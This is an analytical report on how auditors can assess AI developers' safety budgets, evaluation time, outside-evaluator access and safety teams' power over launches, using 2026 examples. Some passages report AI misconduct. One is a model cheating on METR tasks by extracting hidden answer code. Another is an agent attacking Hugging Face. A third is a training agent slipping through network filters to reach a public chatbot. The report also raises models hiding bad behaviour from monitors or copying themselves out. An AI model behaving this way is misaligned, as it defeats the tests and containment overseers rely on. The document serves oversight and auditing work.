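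Whether monitoring counts as safety compute can affect the safety function's total more than anything the company does for its researchers. If Developer A monitored 100 million chip-hours of model use at the same rate, the monitoring would take another 20 million. Counting this as safety compute would more than double the total, from 18 million to 38 million, without giving any safety researcher an extra chip-hour. Outsiders can't convert OpenAI's 20% into a share of its total compute without knowing how much activity the company monitors.

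Security upgrades, filters that block dangerous requests, and training that makes a model more honest all raise the same problem. Pauses are different because they give the safety function no resources, though a company may fairly describe them as a sacrifice for safety. For example, Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new security standards have caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. An auditor should leave those costs and delays out of the safety budget.

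When money or computing power serves both safety and product work, the auditor can ask how much the company would save if it dropped the safety purpose and kept everything else. For example, if a training run that makes a model both more accurate and more honest takes 10 million chip-hours, and would take 9 million without the honesty training, the auditor would count 1 million toward safety. Often nobody knows how much the run would take without the safety work, and then it's better to report shared resources on a separate line than to invent a split.

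Developers and researchers propose rules that would classify doubtful cases differently. Anthropic counts evenly mixed work as capability work. Dean and Larsen are stricter and count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it mainly benefits safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain the reason for being strict. They want to limit the compute that makes AI more capable, so mistaking capability work for something else would do more harm than the opposite mistake. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. A resourcing audit shouldn't copy that, since a small evaluation team may use few chips and still do essential work.

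An audit should list grants to outsiders separately from spending on the developer's own safety teams. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The grant supports valuable independent research, but it doesn't give OpenAI's own evaluators more time or chips. It equals about 0.05% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025.

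The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has promised far more. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes a pledge of $1 billion over a year, after an earlier pledge of $25 billion with no time frame. The money is for health research and for reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, among other causes. An auditor should not count any of it as part of the company's internal safety budget.

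### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

The most useful recent figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out, Soni reports. The company called these estimates conservative because of how it treats mixed work. It also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

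This figure is much better than a bare claim to take safety seriously, because Anthropic stated the denominator and explained how it handled doubtful cases. Its main weakness is that it covers only one week. A large capability run that started or finished that week could have changed the percentage a great deal, and outsiders can't tell whether the week was typical. The figure also doesn't show how old the safety teams' chips were or how often other jobs interrupted their work.

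Anthropic's figures of 6–12% were for safety work in general, as a share of research compute only. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported them as the share of the company's "computing resources" that went to "safety monitoring". If research took 60% of Anthropic's compute that week, 6% of research compute would be 3.6% of the total.

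Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor these figures. Dean and Larsen describe the records this would require. For every research job, the developer would log the owner, chip type, time, code and data. It would then publish its compute allocation regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. The projects would be chosen at random, with bigger ones more likely to be picked.

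Regular reports would make it harder for a company to show outsiders only a favorable week, and the random projects would help catch mislabelled work. But the method may not be precise enough to verify the share of compute spent on safety if that share is small. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep errors to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% that their example gives to research that doesn't improve capabilities.

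### Why AI agents make headcount less useful

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. That is more than five per employee, based on headcount at the end of September. Two teams of 20 people can therefore have very different amounts of labour, depending on how many agents each has the budget to run.

AI agents need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a shortage of either research labour or compute limits what a team gets from the other. For example, good ideas are of little use to a team with no chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes both human and AI work.

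Suppose a safety team and a product team each have 20 people and the same compute for experiments, but the product team's agents give it four times as much labour. In this model the product team progresses about 2.1 times as fast. If it also has four times the compute for experiments, it progresses 4 times as fast, even though the teams have the same headcount. The exponents are a rough guess about software progress and may not fit safety research. But the product team would have a large advantage in any model in which labour and compute both matter.

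An audit should compare how much each team can spend on AI agents per person, which models its agents can use, and how long its agents' experiments wait for chips. The auditor also has to look beyond training runs, because agents mostly use inference compute, the compute for running a finished model. Dean and Larsen propose recording which agent started each research job, which would let an auditor trace the job's cost to a team.

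Safety's share of Anthropic's AI-driven research was 12%, twice its share of research overall. This might mean that the company's safety researchers have good access to agents. It could also mean that the largest training runs, which mostly improve capabilities, count towards the overall total but not towards the work of agents. An auditor could use the scheduler logs to distinguish between these explanations.

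Headcount still matters for work that depends on human judgement. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced, and a model might share the blind spots of the model it is testing. Developer A's 16 available evaluators could run thousands of agents, but they would need time to check what the agents found.

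## Testing whether the evaluation budget fits the release schedule

The hypothetical Developer A has 16 available evaluators. Whether they have enough time depends on how many risks they test for and how thoroughly. An auditor can estimate how many person-days of work one release requires (a person-day is one person working for one day), then compare that with the person-days the launch schedule allows. This is the most direct test of whether an evaluation team has enough resources. The auditor can do it using the evaluation calendar, the staff list and the model access logs.

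### What goes into the estimate

The auditor starts by listing the risk areas, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, because each usually needs its own specialists. The auditor takes the initial list from the developer's safety framework and adds any serious risk the framework omits.

Elicitation probably takes the most skilled labour. Many early evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), so evaluators could ask questions and grade the answers. To test an agent, they have to build a working environment with tools and files, and repair it when it breaks.

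Repeat runs mostly take compute. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A single attempt would reveal the ability 10% of the time, ten attempts 65% and thirty attempts 96%. Attackers can try as often as they like, so one failed attempt is very weak evidence that a model is safe.

Trials with human experts, such as the two for Claude Mythos 5.2, take a lot of time and need booking well ahead.

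Testing safeguards is a separate job: evaluators try to get past the filters and monitoring. If a developer knows its model could help someone make a pathogen and relies on filters to prevent this, it needs far more of this testing than a developer whose model could not give that help.

The time needed to analyse results is easy to underestimate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks, in hours of work for a skilled person, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded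 those attempts. METR considered none of these estimates robust. A team with no time to look for cheating would have counted it as success and reported the highest figure.

Outside evaluators also take up staff time, since someone has to set up their access, answer their questions and check their reports for trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside evaluation as a complement to internal safety work, so the auditor shouldn't subtract it from the internal workload.

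### Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) has the most specific official list of what evaluators need. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to use teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. Examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, and three years' work in the field.

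Signatories also agree to give these teams adequate access to the model, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal workings and written reasoning. Compute budgets should allow long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. Teams should have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

The Code gives a number only for time. Evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the 20 days as a requirement, but the Code's wording allows a shorter period if the developer has a good reason. A new kind of test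 might need longer.

Outside evaluators should get adequate resources on the same basis. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones despite searching early, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. A model qualifies for the second exemption only if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and raises no materially different risk. An auditor should likewise expect less work for a minor update than for a major release.

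Charnock and colleagues point out that in 20 days the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the one it releases. The best solution is probably to do the slow work on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. The estimate should include this extra work.

### Developer A's shortfall

Developer A's safety framework covers five risk areas. The auditor estimates that evaluating each area takes three people 20 working days, including elicitation, repeat runs and tests of safeguards. That comes to 5 × 3 × 20 = 300 person-days. Comparing results across areas and writing them up takes another 60, for a total of 360.

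The company has 30 evaluation posts, but only 16 evaluators are available because the other posts are vacant or their staff are temporarily working on product launches. The evaluators get the model 10 working days before launch.

| Scenario | Evaluators | Days | Person-days | Share of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 16 | 10 | 160 | 44% |
| Fill all posts and end loans | 30 | 10 | 300 | 83% |
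| Double the time | 16 | 20 | 320 | 89% |
| Do both | 30 | 20 | 600 | 167% |

Filling every post would provide just enough person-days for the tests, but none for the 60 person-days of analysis. Doubling the time to 20 days would cover the tests and a third of the analysis. Doing both would provide far more than the company needs for one release. With 20 days, 18 evaluators would be enough in theory, because 15 could run the tests while 3 did the analysis. Developer A could reach 18 by recalling two of the eight evaluators it has lent to product teams. But that schedule would leave no slack for illness or mistakes, and most of the analysis has to wait for test results, so a realistic schedule would run a few days longer.

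If executives say the auditor's estimate is too high, the auditor can try a lower one. If each area needed only two people for 15 days, the total would fall to 210 person-days, and Developer A would still supply only 76% of it. An auditor who finds a shortfall even under such generous assumptions can report it without settling the exact estimate.

An annual total of person-days overstates the time available to test new models, because most of those days fall when there is no new model to test. The company may also cite such a total, for example that 16 evaluators working 220 days a year supply 3,520 person-days, enough for nine full rounds of testing. Evaluators can't find out what a model can do until it is ready, but they can build and debug tests in quiet months, and the auditor should reduce the estimate for any work they have finished in advance.

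If the company can't supply enough person-days for the next launch, it should decide openly which tests to drop. France's national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends first identifying which results matter to a decision, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Dropping a test whose result couldn't affect the launch does much less damage than cutting every test by half.

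### Why more people can't always replace more days

Thirty people working for 12 days also supply 360 person-days, but some work has to happen in order. Suppose the biology team spends five days adapting its tests, four running them, three tracing a bug that made the model refuse harmless questions, five running the tests again, and three on a new method that the second set of results suggested. Extra staff might adapt the tests faster, but nobody can find the bug before the first run or think of the new method before the second.

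Computing limits can also prevent extra staff from speeding up an evaluation. If a full set of repeats takes 12 days at the speed the company allows, adding evaluators won't get it done in 10. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 survey, all three companies that described their limits on outside evaluators' use of a model had set caps, though these were higher than the caps for ordinary customers. An auditor should check whether the company's own evaluators face similar caps.

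Evaluators are often not interchangeable. A hacking specialist can't take over the virology tests, so an evaluation staff of 30 may still have only one person who can do a particular job.

Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, and rarely have time to design new methods, build custom tools or re-run failed tests. But the paper holds staffing constant, so a longer window also means more hours of expert work. It can't show how far a bigger team could make up for a shorter window, and an auditor has to work this out from the order in which the tasks must be done.

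### Checking the estimate against other projects

Recent outside projects suggest that 360 person-days is a modest figure for five risk areas. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* estimates that the review took six people about four person-months in total, or roughly 80 person-days. They reviewed one published argument about one kind of risk and ran no tests on the model. Developer A's 60 days of analysis must cover five risk areas.

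METR spent nearly 140 person-days at Anthropic on a single question, and Apollo Research plans to spend about 500 inside OpenAI on two questions. An internal team could reasonably use less time, because outsiders have to learn how a company works and these projects were meant to go deeper than a routine pre-launch test. Developer A's estimate averages 72 person-days per area, including analysis.

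Estimates of how many staff regulators need are less useful here. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on nine auditing systems in other high-risk industries and concluded that public bodies might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US. They called their capacity estimates rough first approximations, and the figure is for an industry, not one company.

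Public cost figures, such as those from Brundage and colleagues, are mostly for audits of a developer's claims, so an auditor who needs the cost of testing one model should estimate it by adding up salaries, experts' fees and compute costs.

### How a short budget shows up

Evaluators who run out of time still write a report, so the auditor has to look for what they left out.

Weak elicitation is the hardest omission to see, because the result looks like a finding that the model is safe. After testing OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, METR disclosed that it had had relatively little time and had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR expected higher scores with more effort. An internal team may not disclose such limits. One check is whether hobbyists, within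 a month of release, build something with the model that performs far better than the evaluators' version did. If they do, the elicitation was weak.

Skipped repeats are easier to find, because the auditor can compare the number of runs in the scheduler logs with the number in the test plan. A report that gives a success rate without the number of attempts deserves a closer look.

The auditor compares the model identifier in the test logs with that of the released model to find out whether evaluators tested an earlier version. The auditor also compares the date of each final report with the launch date to find late results. Outside testers worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched it on 13 May. Later tests can be useful, especially if they cover features not yet released, but findings from June could not have affected the decision to launch in May.

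### The 2025 reports about OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had just days with o3. It also reports that people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources.

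The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with models fine-tuned, or given extra training, to bring out a dangerous ability, but had done this only with older, less capable models. These tests need special datasets and outside experts, so a company in a hurry has a reason to skip them. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions of a model from before training is complete.

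OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also noted that no standard requires fine-tuning tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

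Published dates support part of the story. METR's work on o3 took about three weeks by its own account and 15 days according to OpenAI's system card. Either is a small fraction of six months, though at least one tester had more than a few days. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers received the final launch candidates of o3 as well as early checkpoints.

The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because evaluators in 2022 and 2023 were inventing many of their methods as they went. Automation could explain much of the reduction since then, but probably not all of it. According to Windows Central, one person told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Evaluators who know what to look for could now find those capabilities much faster, but they may have no automated test for a capability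 that nobody has seen before.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could settle most of this by listing the tests the company ran on GPT-4 and on o3, then sorting the GPT-4 tests missing from the o3 list into those it automated, replaced or dropped.

### How long outside evaluators get

The time outside evaluators had for testing is easier to find because some of them publish it. The blogger miclchen collected these times from system cards and evaluators' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so it's worth checking an entry against its original source before relying on it.

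| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
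| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these periods are shorter than 20 business days. All nine models came out before the European Commission could fine developers, and the first three came out before the Code existed. The list includes only evaluators whose time with the model is public, so it may not be typical. It is also weak evidence about a developer's own evaluators, who can often start on early versions long before outsiders get access.

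In its Summer 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. Only two companies answered, and both chose "more than two weeks", although "more than three" was also an option. The longest access they gave was therefore probably shorter than the Code's example of 20 business days (four weeks).

Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, for a launch on 5 February. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. This was the right response to a short window, and more informative than a rushed assessment. An auditor should ask whether a developer's own evaluators could also decline to give a formal assessment when they have too little time.

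Outside evaluators have limited capacity too. OpenAI told the institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because the two organizations were already working on a longer assessment. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic funding for independent assessments as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund. An evaluator with no free staff can't use the 20 days a developer offers, so the auditor should check when the developer sent the invitation.

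METR now schedules some of its work independently of launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a one-month assessment. METR ran a second exercise from August to October. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports on particular models from 2025 but only two from 2026. Regular assessments remove much of the pressure of a launch date, but they could miss a model that a company trains and releases between them.

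More evaluation time doesn't make up for poor access. For its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, to a version with fewer safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. It still concluded that a traditional pre-release test can't show whether a model has merely learned to hide bad behaviour from monitors, because finding that out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI could also legally block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR reports that the company's review changed none of them.

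### The tested version and internal use

The Summer 2026 survey also asked whether companies had released the same version of their latest flagship model that went through the final round of safety evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. OpenAI's answer is unclear because its entry repeats Google DeepMind's.

Google DeepMind said no, choosing the option for companies that had described all later changes in the model's documentation. But it added that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro that the model card didn't mention. It explained that it considered the earlier 3.0 Pro its last new flagship under its safety framework, and that its full reports give more detail. The changes may well have been harmless, but small amounts of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and outsiders have only the company's word that these were minor. Re-running a short set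 of tests on the final version would be a cheap way to check whether its behavior had changed.

Another survey question was whether outside evaluators had finished before broad internal deployment, when many teams at a company start using a model for normal work. OpenAI answered that they had finished after it, and the only other company to answer said they had finished before it. OpenAI answered before it introduced its current three-stage reviews. In the same survey, it acknowledged that a model with strong hacking skills could sabotage internal research or copy itself out of the company.

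A 20-day test can therefore satisfy the Code's example but finish too late to protect the company from its own model. Suppose Developer A gives all its staff access 10 working days before the public launch. To finish a 20-day evaluation before staff get access, the evaluators would need the model at least 30 working days before launch, and somebody would need the authority to delay access for other staff until the evaluation was finished.

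## Testing whether the safety function can change a decision

An evaluation team can finish its tests on time and still have no effect on what the company does. An auditor should therefore check separately whether the safety function has the power to be informed of decisions, to advise on them, to delay them and to block them, because a company could describe any of these powers as "involving our safety team".

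### The four powers

| Power | Record that proves it | How it can be hollow |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Dated notices of training runs, internal rollouts and launches | Notice arrives after the company has promised customers a date |
| To advise | A written recommendation, dated before the decision, in the file that the decision-maker used | A manager's summary leaves out the main warning |
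| To delay | Launch dates that moved after a safety request | The product was already late for other reasons |
| To block | A cancelled launch, or release software that won't ship a model without safety approval | An executive can replace the approver, or call the model a minor update that needs no review |

Evaluators most need to be informed of decisions that customers never see, such as starting a large training run or giving a new model to all staff. If evaluators at the hypothetical Developer A learn about an internal rollout from the same email as everyone else, they can't influence it.

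Advice is the easiest power to grant, because executives give up very little by receiving a memo. A warning can also get weaker before it reaches them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group tries to keep its recommendations "targeted and non-disruptive" while still reducing severe risks. This is sensible, since a narrow fix sometimes works as well as a long delay, but it could lead members to recommend less than the evidence warrants. An auditor can check for this by comparing the evaluators' first draft with the recommendation executives received.

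The auditor can check a claim that the safety team can block a release by reading the permission settings in the release software. If a product manager can ship a model without the safety approver's sign-off, the approval is a convention that the software doesn't enforce. The auditor should also count how often staff use any emergency procedure to bypass the approval. Once in two years is reasonable, but a company that does so for every third launch doesn't have a working approval process.

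Whether a safety team should have an absolute veto is debatable. Safety staff don't bear the cost of a delay, and executives who fear a veto may tell them less. But executives are most likely to override advice when a launch is worth a lot of money, which is when the company most needs someone who can say no. A good compromise would be to let the head of safety delay any launch until the board has heard the objection. Executives could still go ahead, but they would first have to persuade people who don't run the launch.

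### Reporting lines, pay and the board

The auditor should find out who sets the head of safety's pay, who can dismiss them, who approves the safety budget and who can override a safety recommendation. If one executive holds all these powers, the head of safety has to raise objections with the person who controls their pay and job.

OpenAI gives its chief executive several of these powers. Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and members, provides the resources for carrying out the framework, and makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, so the group can't hold up a launch by failing to reach a view. Members serve for one year, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them.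 Short terms bring in new people, but a member who objects often may not be reappointed.

These rules date from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An auditor therefore has to check which version applied on the date of each decision.

The board is the main check on OpenAI's leaders and can reverse their decisions. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that OpenAI gave the Safety and Security Committee the power to delay releases over safety concerns when it turned the group into an independent board committee. But directors can only use this power if they hear about a dispute before the launch, and they may never hear about it if only executives brief them.

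An auditor can test the head of safety's access to the board by checking calendars and minutes for how often they met directors without other executives present, and who wrote the agenda. It also matters whether the head of safety can request a meeting at short notice, because a regular quarterly meeting may come too late to affect a launch that is days away.

### Measure 8.1 of the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice* divides responsibility for a model's most serious risks into four parts: oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. Measure 8.1 describes one way to allocate them. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research and product own the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management and conducts risk assessments. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, gives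 the board assurance that risk management is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create that risk. Otherwise the same person could set a launch date, judge whether the model was safe enough to release on that date, and report to the board that the launch had gone well.

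This separation is not strictly required. Measure 8.1 requires developers to define responsibilities clearly and allocate them to suit their structure. A developer that follows the whole arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. One that doesn't can still try to show that it complies in another way. Small and medium-sized companies have lighter conditions.

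OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 is a useful test case because it put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Chief research officer Mark Chen said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in model, product and launch decisions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The change may well help safety staff hear about plans sooner, but if Glaese is also the executive who monitors risk, OpenAI probably can't rely on the presumption.

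OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company complies with the Code, assigns oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU. It names no monitoring executive, but refers readers to Appendix B, which gives much of the monitoring work to the Safety Advisory Group. An executive may still hold that role, so an auditor should ask for the name. The auditor should also find out whether the Irish directors have ever questioned a decision that executives made in the United States.

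Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show this information to the AI Office on request. They don't have to keep it in one place, so an auditor who wants to use it as evidence may have to assemble the log.

### The decision-log test

The most direct test of authority is to collect every formal objection the safety function made in a year and find out what happened to each. An objection is any written statement to a decision-maker that the company should not proceed, or should do so only on certain conditions. Emails should count as well as official forms, because otherwise a company could reduce the number of recorded objections by making the form long enough to discourage people from filing it.

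For each objection, the auditor records who made it, what they asked for, who decided, what the company did and why. Reasons should count only if someone wrote them down before the launch. The auditor should search the launch files as well as the safety team's own, since an objection that appears only in the safety team's files may never have reached anyone who could act on it.

Developer A's safety function made 12 formal objections last year. One led to a delay and four to changes in safeguards. Executives overrode the other seven and gave written reasons for only two.

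Five of the 12 objections (42%) changed something. That share may be reasonable, since safety staff can be wrong and some of the objections may have been minor. The five overrides without written reasons are more worrying, because nobody can tell whether the executives understood the objections or even read them. A useful written reason, unlike "Approved for business reasons", addresses the specific concern, names the person who accepted the remaining risk, and describes what evidence would change the decision.

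The auditor should also compare each outcome with what the safety staff asked for. Suppose that in three of the four cases where Developer A changed its safeguards, the evaluators had asked for three more weeks of testing and got an extra filter instead. The company would have responded, but its safety function would have much less power to delay a release than the totals suggest.

The auditor can test for parity by looking at objections from other departments. If executives overrode only 1 of 10 objections from the company's lawyers, and wrote down why, the lawyers would seem to have much higher standing than the safety staff. Lawyers' objections may be stronger on average, because the law sets clearer limits than safety research does, so the auditor should read a sample of objections from both groups.

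The lack of a disaster after any of the seven overrides is weak evidence that the decisions to override were right, though executives may cite it. If each override independently carried a 5% chance of serious harm, there would still be about a 70% chance that none of the seven caused any.

### What few objections can mean

A year without formal objections from safety staff may reflect an excellent safety culture, in which evaluators raise problems months before launch and product managers fix them before anyone needs to write a memo. It may also mean that evaluators have learned that objecting is useless or bad for their careers, or that an executive persuaded them to withdraw objections before the committee met.

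Drafts can help distinguish these explanations. If cooperation is good, early product plans should change after safety staff comment on them. For example, one draft might give an AI agent access to users' email by default, and after an evaluator points out the danger, the next might require permission. If staff are keeping quiet, the evaluators' reports may get milder between versions without any new test results. A first draft might recommend against launching, while the final version mentions "areas for continued monitoring".

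In interviews, the auditor can ask safety staff when they last thought a launch should wait and what they did about it. The auditor should also ask product managers what they last changed because of a safety concern. If the two groups really cooperate, they will tend to describe the same changes. If several evaluators privately wanted a delay but none asked for one, an empty log of delay requests suggests that staff are not raising their concerns.

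The Code's Measure 8.3 suggests further evidence, including anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and a lack of retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. An auditor can also check what happened to the people who objected last year. If most of them have left or moved to other work, their colleagues may be less willing to object.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, and addressed an open letter to the board and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals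 were unrelated to raising concerns. Even if that is true, the dismissals could have frightened other staff. An auditor could compare how often and how bluntly staff objected in the months before and after, allowing for the number of launches in each period.

An objection log can also miss problems that everyone has come to accept. David Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's safety reports, blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Staff who see a rushed launch as normal are unlikely to log an objection to it.

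### Override and halting rules at four developers

Developers' safety policies commonly include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But a condition for halting is of little use unless it is clear who decides that the condition has been met and who can then stop the work.

OpenAI's rules are fairly clear, but they give the safety function little formal power because leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index recommends ending this override power. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. But Appendix B doesn't require leadership to write down why it rejected a recommendation, which is what an auditor most needs for the decision-log test.

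Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on risk assessments, so the role is more than advisory. But assessing how dangerous a model is differs from deciding whether to release it, and Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview outside its formal process. The index recommends that Anthropic restore the pause commitments it weakened in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

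The institute couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from executives, can halt a deployment. It recommends that the company define decision-making authority clearly, appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. An auditor could separately ask several people there who could stop a launch scheduled for the next day. If their answers differed, the company would have no dependable power to halt a launch, whatever its framework contained.

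Meta has published a more detailed framework than before, and the institute credits Meta for including provisions on loss of control. The institute recommends that Meta set up ways to audit the framework. Until Meta does, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company would follow its own rules when a launch was at stake.

The institute found that all four companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some have made pausing depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. The company must first conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

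This has some logic, because holding back a model prevents less harm if criminals can already use a rival's. But such conditions make it harder for safety staff to win an argument, because after showing that their own company's model is dangerous, they may also have to argue about a rival's model that they can't inspect.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its findings don't cover that summer and autumn, when OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models and cancelled a launch. These decisions show that the company will sometimes slow down, but they are weaker evidence that its safety function can make it do so.

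In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

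The *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, so a rule that OpenAI wrote in advance probably contributed to the August pause. This is a good sign, because executives find a written rule harder to ignore than a colleague's advice. But the attack on Hugging Face had also embarrassed OpenAI publicly, and a company in that position might well pause even if its safety staff had no influence.

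Public accounts don't establish who ordered the August pause. Chief executive Sam Altman explained it as part of a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Altman has the final say under the framework, so he would probably have announced the pause whoever proposed it. The best evidence would be the earliest written proposal to pause, including its author, date and proposed length. If safety staff had asked for six weeks, the two-week pause would look more like a compromise.

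The September pause followed a containment failure. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether someone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

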